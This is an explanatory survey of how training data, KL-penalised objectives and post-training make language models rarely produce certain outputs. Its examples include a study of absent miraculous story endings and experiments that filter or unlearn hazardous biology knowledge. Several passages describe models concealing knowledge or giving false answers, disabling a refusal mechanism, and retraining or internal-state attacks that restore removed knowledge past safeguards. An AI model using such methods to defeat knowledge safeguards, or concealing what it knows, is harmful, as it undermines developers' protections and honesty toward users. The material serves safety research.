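# How training data, architecture and objectives can suppress classes of outputs in AI models

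## What it means for a trained model to suppress an output

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. The chatbots that answer questions, write code and draft letters are language models that went through several more rounds of training after learning to predict text. They can produce a wide range of writing, but they rarely produce some kinds of output. A chatbot may repeat the same few jokes, answer a question wrongly even though it has learned the right answer, or decline to criticise a particular ruler.

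Training suppresses a class of outputs when it makes them much rarer than a stated comparison would predict, although the model has the knowledge or skill to produce them. Often a model doesn't produce an output because it never learned the material, which is not suppression. Showing suppression therefore requires evidence that the outputs are rare and that the model could have produced them, and evidence for one is usually not evidence for the other.

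### From scores to text

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. These scores, called logits, can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

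In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-service system with only four possible next tokens. "Look up the order" has a logit of 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A separate program, the decoder, then picks a token. If it always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding), the denial never appears. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), the denial appears about once in fifty draws. The chosen token is added to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next one.

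The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, the model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. Because any exact wording is rare, it only makes sense to talk about suppressing a class of outputs, such as all answers that name the right city.

Decoder settings can also remove an output. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of denial to 0.1%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 7.9%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero. Developers use them because sampling from the full range of tokens often yields unnatural text, the problem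 that *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) starts from. With k set to 3, the toy system can never deny a request, although the network still assigns denial a probability of 1.9%. To measure the effect of training, an experimenter has to keep these settings fixed or read the probabilities directly.

### What each stage of training changes

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The network repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually open family of models, for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the saved versions from every stage. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, with 32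 billion parameters, work on the base model took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine.

Pretraining produces a base model, whose probabilities roughly follow what is common in its training text. Material missing from that text, whether by accident or because someone filtered it out, is called a data gap. Other material is present but hard for the network to learn. Every architecture and training method has an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others from the same data.

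Base models continue text and do not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a base model and a fully trained assistant. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. The assistant, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training is the set of later training stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

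Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of post-training. The model learns to imitate example responses, still predicting one token at a time. Because probabilities must add up to one, making the examples more likely lowers the total probability of all other responses, even though nothing in the procedure marks them as bad. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes the limiting case, in which each prompt has a single target answer and a perfectly trained, fully flexible model would give that answer a probability of one.

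Preference training works on whole responses. People or other models judge which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict these judgements, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second network and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods use negative examples as well as positive ones. Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of this with a set of pairs in which a strong model had written the preferred responses and a weak model the rejected ones. Further training to imitate only the preferred responses lowered their model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The contrast between the responses provided information that the preferred responses alone did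 not. Negative examples also let preference training directly reduce the probability of a kind of response, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduces it only by making other responses more likely.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, so the reward does not depend on subjective judgment. In mathematics, the reward is typically 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Ettinger and colleagues use a method in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so Ettinger and colleagues drop it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, states that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes."

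According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training adds very little knowledge; the model learns what it knows in pretraining, and the later stages mostly teach it a format and a style. If that is right, an assistant that fails to give an answer will often have a base model that could have given it, and suppression should be a common explanation for what assistants leave out. Post-training can also greatly change the probabilities of outputs a model already knows how to produce, an effect the hypothesis doesn't address because it is about knowledge.

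### How a small difference in reward becomes a large one

A model trained purely for reward tends to drift away from sensible text, because no reward captures everything that people want from an answer. Developers therefore often add a cost for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is an average, taken over the outputs of the new model, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. Training then tries to maximise

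average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β means a stronger pull back to the starting model.

The best possible solution follows in two steps. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so the quantity "reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)" must be the same for every answer. Rearranging that gives

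new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": one divides by the total at the end so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and through control theory, and remarks that the literature on fine-tuning largely rediscovered it.

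Suppose a prompt has two acceptable answers, A and B, each with a starting probability of 50%, and A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's. A slight majority preference for A among the people who judged the responses could produce that gap. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies A's odds by exp(0.1/0.1), which is about 2.7, and the split becomes 73 to 27. With β = 0.02, the factor is exp(5), about 148, and the split becomes 99.3 to 0.7. B has nearly disappeared, although nobody judged it a bad answer and its reward was almost as high as A's.

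A higher starting probability protects an answer less than it seems to. If B begins at 90% and A at 10%, with the same reward gap of 0.1 in A's favour, B ends at 77% when β = 0.1 but at only 6% when β = 0.02. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) analyse these ratios in detail in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and point out that β is commonly as low as 0.001. At that setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as a rival that started out equally likely.

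If A and B are both correct and both earn a reward of 1, however, the exponential factors cancel and the ratio of their frequencies stays the same for any β. A correct answer that started out a ninth as frequent as another stays a ninth as frequent.

An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the starting model gives no probability to successful answers on a prompt, the best solution under the penalty is the starting model, unchanged. Conversely, an output that starts with some probability keeps some, as long as rewards are finite and β is above zero. Softmax never yields an exact zero either, so strictly speaking every string of tokens remains possible. In practice, an answer that would appear once in a billion attempts is effectively absent, because training will never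 sample it and so can never reward it.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Because every option keeps a probability above zero, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the formula as a guarantee against mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical responses. GX-Chen and colleagues require all highly rewarded responses to have a high probability, and by that standard even perfect training on the same objective often produces a collapsed model. The second standard is the useful one for questions about suppression, because a user will practically never see an answer that appears once in 10⁴³ tries.

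The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training runs don't reach. Some runs also omit the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it from their RLVR stage and called this common practice. Without the penalty, all answers with the highest reward score equally under the objective, and which of them the model still produces depends on how the training run happens to go.

### Five explanations for a missing output

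The simplest explanation for a missing output is that the model never learned the material. For example, a model without web access has no information about the score of a football match played after its training data were collected. This is not suppression, even if the answer is consistently missing.

Other material is **learned but hard to retrieve**. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the rock band Oasis, whose first concert was at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The paper's test distinguishes this from ignorance by first having the model continue the original passage from just before the fact appears, then asking about the fact in several wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of the facts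 in the test, but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. This difficulty may date from the way the model first learned the fact, so it is not suppression by itself. It is suppression if an earlier version of the model retrieved the fact easily and later training made it much harder to retrieve.

An output can also be **rare by default but available on request**. Default behaviour is what a model does when the prompt asks for no particular view, style or kind of answer. In an example from Dierking and colleagues, an assistant asked for a dinner recipe may nearly always suggest meat or cheese, but still produce a good vegan recipe when the user mentions being vegan. If the base model suggested vegan recipes just as rarely, post-training did not suppress them. Suppression in this sense need not be a fault, because a model has to favour some answers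 when the prompt doesn't specify a kind.

In a fourth group of cases, the answer is **withheld by refusal or falsehood**. An assistant that can explain how to pick a simple door lock may instead say that it cannot help, or that it has no information about locks. If training produced this behaviour, it is the clearest kind of suppression. A false answer is harder to detect than a refusal because a model that hides an answer and a model that never had it can produce the same wrong output, as Dingeto (2026) points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*.

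Finally, an output may be **no longer available even on request**. For example, an assistant might be trained so heavily towards warmth that a user who asks for a blunt two-line rejection letter gets three kind paragraphs, however they phrase the request, where an earlier version would have written the two lines. Such a model has lost steerability, which is how reliably a model produces a kind of output when prompted for it. Dierking and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The model may no longer be able to identify which response fits the request, or it may be able to but still not produce that response.

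Whether this last case counts as suppression depends on what "has the skill" means. Dingeto counts knowledge as concealed if someone can recover it without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), for example with a prompt or a password, and as erased if no such method works. Yet he accepts that a little further training can bring back some knowledge that this test counts as erased. A skill that returns after a few examples was probably not lost in the same sense as one that needs full retraining, so it seems most sensible to treat a quick return as evidence of suppression and a slow one as evidence of loss, though there is no sharp boundary between them.

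### Rarer than what?

An output is only rare compared with something else, and the choice of comparison largely determines what a finding can show. For a claim about post-training, the natural comparison is the base model, which is the same network before the later stages. But base models ramble, as the example of the 2006 president showed, so researchers first have to prompt them into the right format, and a badly chosen prompt can make a base model look less capable or more varied than it is. An earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, can narrow the cause down to a single stage, but few developers release one for every stage.

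Most people who complain that chatbots all sound alike are comparing them with human writing. This comparison can show that a model's output is narrower than what people produce, but not when the narrowing happened, because the gap may go back to the pretraining data. The remaining option is to make the same request about different subjects, such as asking for criticism of two heads of state. If the model refuses to criticize one but fully answers the request about the other, the refusal can't be explained by a general inability or reluctance to write criticism. It could still result from a lack of information, since the training data may contain far more about one leader than about the other.

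### Kinds of evidence

Researchers who study missing outputs rely on five kinds of evidence:

- Counting outputs means putting the same request many times and recording how often each kind of answer appears.
- Asking directly means requesting the missing output by name, or offering it among several options, and it is the simplest form of elicitation, the attempt to get a model to show knowledge or skill that its ordinary answers do not show.
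- Reading internal states means looking for the information in the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers.
- Comparing checkpoints means running one test on versions of the model saved before and after a training stage.
- Retraining means changing the training data, or adding a little further training, and seeing whether the output comes back or disappears.

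Counting a model's outputs can establish that one kind is rare, but it gives almost no information about why. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways. A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as altering the internal state and seeing the answer change.

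Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, combined most of these methods. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes on the models' internal states distinguished the two well, but the models' own answers distinguished them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers worse. In the two model families with a checkpoint for every stage, the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether negated statements were true. Several base models answered poorly, although probes could read the truth almost perfectly from their internal states, and post-training corrected the answers. Laubrock then retrained a model with 2,000 correctly labelled news texts added to otherwise identical data. This improved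 its judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgements of chat messages.

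## A study that found no supernatural solutions in 300 responses

A simple way to look for suppression is to count how often a kind of output appears and then ask the model for it directly. Shigemura (2026), an independent researcher, did this for non-causal solutions, in which a problem is resolved by something such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence rather than by anything a person could do. Myths and folk tales contain many such solutions, so the pretraining text of any large model almost certainly does too.

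Shigemura turned each of ten scenarios into two prompts, one asking for a story and one for practical advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each answered every prompt five times. None of the 300 responses, half of them stories, resolved its problem by non-causal means. In 90 separate trials, 30 per model, Shigemura explicitly asked for non-causal solutions, and the models supplied them 80 to 87% of the time.

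Shigemura concludes that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and safe, creates broad exclusion zones in the output space. This argument depends mostly on the stories. A miracle is a legitimate way to end a story, so Shigemura takes its absence there as a sign that the models have learned a general principle about solutions. If miracles were missing only from practical advice, the models might just have learned not to give bad advice. Shigemura also counts the result against the view that whatever is in the training data will turn up in the outputs.

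Shigemura measures what models can say separately from what they do say, a distinction that people who complain about chatbots often overlook, and states the claim clearly enough to test. Shigemura also acknowledges several weaknesses in the design, which matter a good deal because a count of zero is not enough to support the conclusion.

### What zero out of 300 rules out

Suppose that a class of endings has a true rate *p* and that the responses are independent. The chance that none of 300 responses falls in the class is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which gives these values:

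| True rate | Expected number in 300 | Chance of seeing none | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.00002% | more than 99.999% |
| 1% | 3 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.3% | 0.9 | 41% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% | 26% |

A zero is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it hardly helps to decide between one in a thousand and one in a million. (Shigemura gives an upper limit of 1.2%, which is slightly higher because it allows a 2.5% chance of missing the class instead of 5%.)

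Whether a rate below 1% is surprising depends on the rate one had reason to expect. If people answering the same prompts used a miracle 5% of the time, finding none in 300 responses would be striking. If they used one 0.1% of the time, a model that imitated them perfectly would still produce no miracles in about three out of four studies of this size. Similarly, a model that reproduced its training data exactly would rarely produce endings that are rare in the data, so finding no miracles doesn't refute the argument about training data unless such endings are reasonably common there.

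For the advice prompts, the expected rate is surely close to zero, since advisers rarely suggest supernatural solutions. That leaves 150 stories, and finding none in those stories only rules out rates above about 2%, assuming the stories are independent.

The stories aren't independent either, because they came from only ten prompts, and repeating a prompt adds much less variety than one might think. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them the names Elias and Mara. Using several models doesn't fully solve the problem, because different models tend to give similar answers. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles with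 two to six correct solutions. Any two of its three main models favoured the same solution on 63 to 81% of the symbolic puzzles, compared with about 30% expected if one of the two chose at random.

In the extreme case, where the prompt alone determined the kind of ending, Shigemura's 150 stories would amount to ten observations. If 26% of all such prompts led to a miraculous ending, a random set of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the stories rule out only rates above a threshold between 2% and 26%, depending on how similar the stories from each prompt are across repeats and models.

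### The missing expected rate

Shigemura did not have human writers or a base model answer the prompts. The closest human comparison is in *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026). *StoryScope* took 10,272 published short stories, used a model to infer a writing prompt for each, and had five models write stories from the same prompts. The protagonist's choices resolved 46% of the human stories and 69% of the AI stories. In the rest, external events played at least some part. Models seem to rely less on external events to resolve stories than published authors do. But external events also include storms, wars and other people's decisions, so these figures don't measure how often miracles occur, and ordinary events could account for the whole gap.

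The human rate may well be low, because writers have reasons to avoid such endings. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) says that *deus ex machina* mysteries, in which the clues contribute nothing to the solution, generally attract criticism for breaking a genre convention. A model trained on published fiction could learn to avoid these endings without any training aimed at the supernatural.

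Training data could also supply an expected rate. Hamilton and Mimno searched the open training data of Olmo 3. The name Elias appears 2,428 times per million words in their generated stories, but 53 times per million in the stories used for Olmo 3's post-training and 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. This is much better evidence than Shigemura's zero that outputs can depart from training data, because it includes rates for both. A similar count of miraculous endings would provide a rate to compare with Shigemura's zero, but the developers of the three models he tested have not released their training data.

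A low count could also result from a narrow default plot. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to generate 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. They overwhelmingly follow one pattern, in which someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. When a model nearly always ends its stories one way, a researcher who looks for any other particular ending is likely to find none. This would still be a loss of variety, but it wouldn't mean that training had excluded miracles in particular.

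Models also don't avoid the supernatural altogether. In one of Hamilton and Mimno's examples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was asked only to write a story, and it wrote about a lighthouse that signals to the stars and a keeper who tends a captured nebula. This magic is part of the setting and doesn't solve anyone's problem, so the example is compatible with the narrower claim that models put magic into stories but don't use it to resolve them.

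### Doubtful cases and direct requests

Shigemura coded every response alone and counted doubtful cases as causal. Suppose a story ends when a stranger turns up with the missing key. One reader may see an unexplained coincidence, while another sees an earlier hint that explains the visit. Treating such stories as causal pushes the count of non-causal solutions towards zero. If six of the 300 responses changed category, the rate would be 2%. Readers often disagree about narrative features, and two people who answered 240 questions about them for Russell and colleagues gave the same answer only 77% of the time.

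The direct requests have a different weakness, which is that listing miraculous solutions is a different task from choosing one while writing a story and making the ending work. Hou and Tang kept the task the same when they tested whether a model could reach a solution it rarely gave. They added facts to the puzzle that ruled out every other solution, then asked again. On the symbolic puzzles, the models then found the remaining solution 95 to 100% of the time on average, including solutions that had made up only 4 to 10% of their answers before the facts were added. But this doesn't show that the models had considered those solutions the first time, because the added facts also make the puzzle easier.

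The equivalent for stories would be to repeat the original prompt with an added instruction that a miracle must resolve the problem. Current models could probably do this easily. If so, miraculous endings would be rare by default but available on request, which would not be enough to show suppression.

### Why alignment training is only one possible cause

All three models were finished assistants, and Shigemura did not compare them with earlier versions, so the study can't show which stage of training caused any real shortage of miracles. The cause could be the pretraining text, the example responses in supervised fine-tuning, or judges who prefer plausible plots. Shigemura also used the models through their web interfaces, where developers can add their own instructions to a conversation.

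One paper Shigemura cites to support the alignment explanation is about pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered their measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but persisted through post-training. If the result is relevant to story endings, it is a reason to examine the pretraining data too.

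Alignment training could still be responsible. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found that disabling the refusal mechanism in three small models raised the supernatural belief they expressed, though answering a survey is very different from ending a story. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) considers a similar explanation for how assistants treat religious belief, and predicts from it that the base model and its tuned version should differ. That prediction also applies here.

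### An experiment that would test the claim

A better test would use the saved versions of an open model family such as Olmo 3. The base model and each later version would write stories from the same prompts with the same decoder settings, and human writers would also write stories from those prompts. A title page from an invented anthology would be a safer way to prompt the base model than a few sample stories, because the model might copy the samples' endings.

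Since repeating a prompt adds so little, the experimenter should use a different prompt for each story. Finding no supernatural solutions in 1,000 stories from varied prompts would put the rate below about 0.3%. Some prompts should ask for fairy tales or legends of saints, where miracles are conventional and the expected rate is well above zero. Two annotators, not told who wrote each story, would code the endings and record doubtful cases separately.

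Each prompt would come in three versions: the plain request, the request with permission to include supernatural elements, and the request with a miraculous ending required. If permission alone led the models to include miracles, they would probably be treating a plain request as a request for realism.

If people and the base model used miracles in 5% of their stories and the final assistant used them in 0.1%, that would be strong evidence that post-training suppressed them. The stage at which the rate fell would narrow down the cause. If the base model's rate were already as low as the assistant's, post-training would not be the cause. If all three rates were close to zero, there would be no difference to explain.

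The versions being compared must differ only in their training, which is easy to get wrong. Hou and Tang compared three checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think and found that the checkpoint saved after preference training gave its most common solution 6 percentage points more often than the checkpoint saved before it. But the two checkpoints also had different default system prompts (instructions placed before the user's request), so Hou and Tang could not attribute the increase to preference training.

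Counting stories will not detect changes in rates far below one in a thousand. But if a model's weights are open, an experimenter can cut a story off at its crisis, add either a miraculous ending or an ordinary one, and measure the probability each checkpoint assigns to both. If miraculous endings became less likely relative to ordinary ones at the same training stage across many stories and wordings, the experimenter could repeat that stage with more miraculous endings in the data and see whether the drop was smaller.

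## Knowledge kept out of the training data

A gap in the training data could explain why Shigemura's three models wrote no miraculous endings. Researchers who assemble their own training data can test this kind of explanation directly. They train one model on all the data and another on the same data with the texts on one subject removed. If only the second model fails on that subject, the missing texts are the reason.

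When a model fails because the relevant knowledge was kept out of its training data, the cause is a data gap rather than suppression. But researchers can compare a model built without that knowledge with one whose knowledge may only be hidden.

### A model that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters to find out whether a developer could publish a model's weights without also publishing dangerous knowledge about biology. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

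Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computation per document. Its first stage is a list of key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. A document passes unless it contains at least two of the terms, and about 92% of documents pass. The rest go to a small classifier, which predicts whether each document is about the subject or only shares some vocabulary with it. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

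O'Brien and colleagues used these stages differently for the two filtered models in their main comparison. For the first, they skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a shorter final phase with more high-quality and specialised text. The second model had the same pretraining data, but the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in annealing, and the filter removed only 4.96% of all annealing documents. Deleting everything the word list flags is crude, since *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's precision at 44%, so more than half of what it flags is about something else.

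A third model was trained on the unfiltered data. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and some documents were used twice for the filtered models to reach that total.

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing among the four options scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions, in which they measured the probability the model gives each answer without showing it the other options.

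The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice test they scored below the unfiltered model, though some post-training methods lowered the score further. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in everyday reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. The experiment compares models with very little knowledge to one with a modest amount, because the researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it answered half of the original questions correctly. The unfiltered model was also weaker than other open models of its size.

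### Relearning as a test for hidden knowledge

A model that scores at chance on a subject may still have stored the facts without generating them. To check, researchers retrain the model on the subject and measure how much text it needs to match an ordinary model. As with lost skills, quick recovery suggests that the model already had the knowledge, because a model without it would have to learn each fact from the new text.

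The expectation of a quick return comes from an older experiment. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. One network counted how often a certain letter occurs in a string. Suppose it counts a's and is then fine-tuned to count b's, on strings that always contain three more b's than a's. The network can get every answer right by still counting a's and adding three. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper, and found that fine-tuning typically produced one and left the underlying ability intact.

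Such a network seems from its outputs to have lost the ability to count a's, but a probe could still read the old count from its internal states. Removing a few weights or neurons restored the old behaviour, as did a few steps of training on the original task. Jain and colleagues saw the same quick revival in a language model trained on simple children's stories. A wrapper over intact knowledge is suppression in the strict sense. The models were small, though, and the fine-tuning adjusted them 10 to 1,000 times more gently than pretraining usually does, so heavier post-training may change more.

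The most informative version of the test is to retrain the model on text unrelated to the subject. Such text can't teach the missing facts, so if the model starts answering correctly again, it must have had them all along. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on their filtered models and on models treated with circuit breaking, one of the strongest post-training methods for removing knowledge. Circuit breaking trains a network so that texts on the unwanted subject produce internal states unrelated to their original ones, while the states for other texts stay the same. After retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-breaking models quickly regained their biology scores, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the Wikipedia text didn't help the filtered models on the test, it is very unlikely to have taught the circuit-breaking models the answers.

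Retraining on the subject itself is a harder test, because the new text does contain relevant facts. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the amount used in the original training, and the filtered models resisted throughout. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands, but they expect that obtaining good retraining text would be harder.

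Shilov and colleagues compared the methods in a single experiment, with a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They removed biology in several ways and counted the tokens of biology text that each version needed to predict such text as well as an ordinary model:

| How biology was removed | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
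| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Learning biology in separate parts of the network, then deleting them | 92 million |

The unlearning method, RMU, pushes the network's internal states for the unwanted subject towards a random direction. In the last method, proposed by Shilov and colleagues, texts labelled as biology adjust only a reserved set of neurons and attention heads (components that combine information from different positions in the text) during training, and the experimenters then set those components to zero. Although this model was trained on biology texts, it relearned the subject as slowly as the most strictly filtered model. Deleting the components that stored the knowledge seems to come close to never having taught it, whereas scrambling the knowledge with RMU does not.

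An attack can raise a filtered model's test scores without recovering the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues directly altered the filtered models' internal states, scores rose on the multiple-choice test but not on the test with separate answers. They suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. They also tried to deepen the gap in the models' knowledge by training them on documents full of deliberate errors about biology. This often raised the filtered models' scores too, perhaps because familiarity with the vocabulary was enough to exploit hints in the questions.

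### Filtering single tokens

Training data is hard to filter by whole documents, because a text about one subject often contains a few sentences about another. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from the occasional French phrase in them. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a small model trained on children's stories from learning Spanish, and found that it became much better at predicting Spanish if the filter missed even a few of the Spanish stories.

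Rathi and Radford filtered medical knowledge token by token. They trained a classifier to judge each token from the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They compared two ways of using its labels. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so they never enter the input. Both methods keep the rest of the document in the training data. When medical knowledge was suppressed equally, token filtering reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than deleting whole documents did.

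The effect of filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In free answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models still used medical words, but almost always wrongly. One called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria".

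The factor of 7,000 applies to the model before any retraining, and the differences in how much text the models needed to relearn were much smaller. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the model trained on placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as a model treated with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

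Rathi and Radford also found that probes on the filtered models could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but did badly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model can thus represent that a text is medical while knowing very little medicine, so a successful probe for a topic is weak evidence of hidden knowledge about it.

The second result is that, after training to decline health questions, the model with medical tokens removed declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because it only had to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Since this model refused questions it could not have answered, a refusal doesn't show that a model is withholding an answer.

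Because subjects overlap, filters also create unintended gaps in a model's knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with about one billion parameters and measured its loss on exam questions. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so a higher loss means worse performance. It rose by 1.27 on medical questions and by 0.44 on biology questions, which the researchers had wanted to preserve, but by only 0.03 on other subjects. Someone who tested only the finished model might mistake the weakness in biology for an effect of post-training.

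### What slow relearning leaves open

Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to know whether training could do more than leave a gap in a model's knowledge. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining on the filtered data, they inserted one step of gradient ascent, which adjusted the weights to make each actual next token less likely in medical documents that the filter had removed. They then retrained the finished models on PubMed, a large collection of biomedical papers, and counted how many tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting new PubMed text. The table gives these counts in millions.

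| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with reversed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the model trained with reversed steps needed about 20 times as much training to relearn medicine as the model that was only filtered, even though it had encountered more medical text. This makes it harder to treat the amount of training needed as a simple measure of missing knowledge. The reversed steps may have erased medical knowledge that had leaked through the filter. They may also have left the network in a state from which medicine is unusually hard to learn, in which case the measure would partly reflect that difficulty. Glarou and Jaggi leave the question open.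 They call their method suppression, but whether it fits the strict sense of the word depends on how much medical knowledge remains in the model.

The amount of retraining needed to restore removed knowledge is also hard to compare across experiments. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with 224 million parameters caught up with the unfiltered model after 0.12 million tokens, while the filtered model of similar size that Shilov and colleagues trained needed 85 million. This is likely because Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages and retrained them on research papers. A model can get better at predicting research papers by learning their style and layout, so it may match the unfiltered model on this measure while still having less medical knowledge. Token counts are most informative when the models differ only in how the experimenters removed the knowledge and the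 final test measures factual knowledge.

A model's loss before retraining is an even poorer guide to how much retraining it will need. Glarou and Jaggi compared models whose ordinary and reversed training steps either shared the running averages used to scale updates or kept separate ones. At 113 million parameters, the loss on medical text rose by 10.99 with shared averages and by 0.47 with separate ones. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining, and the two models needed almost the same number of tokens to catch up.

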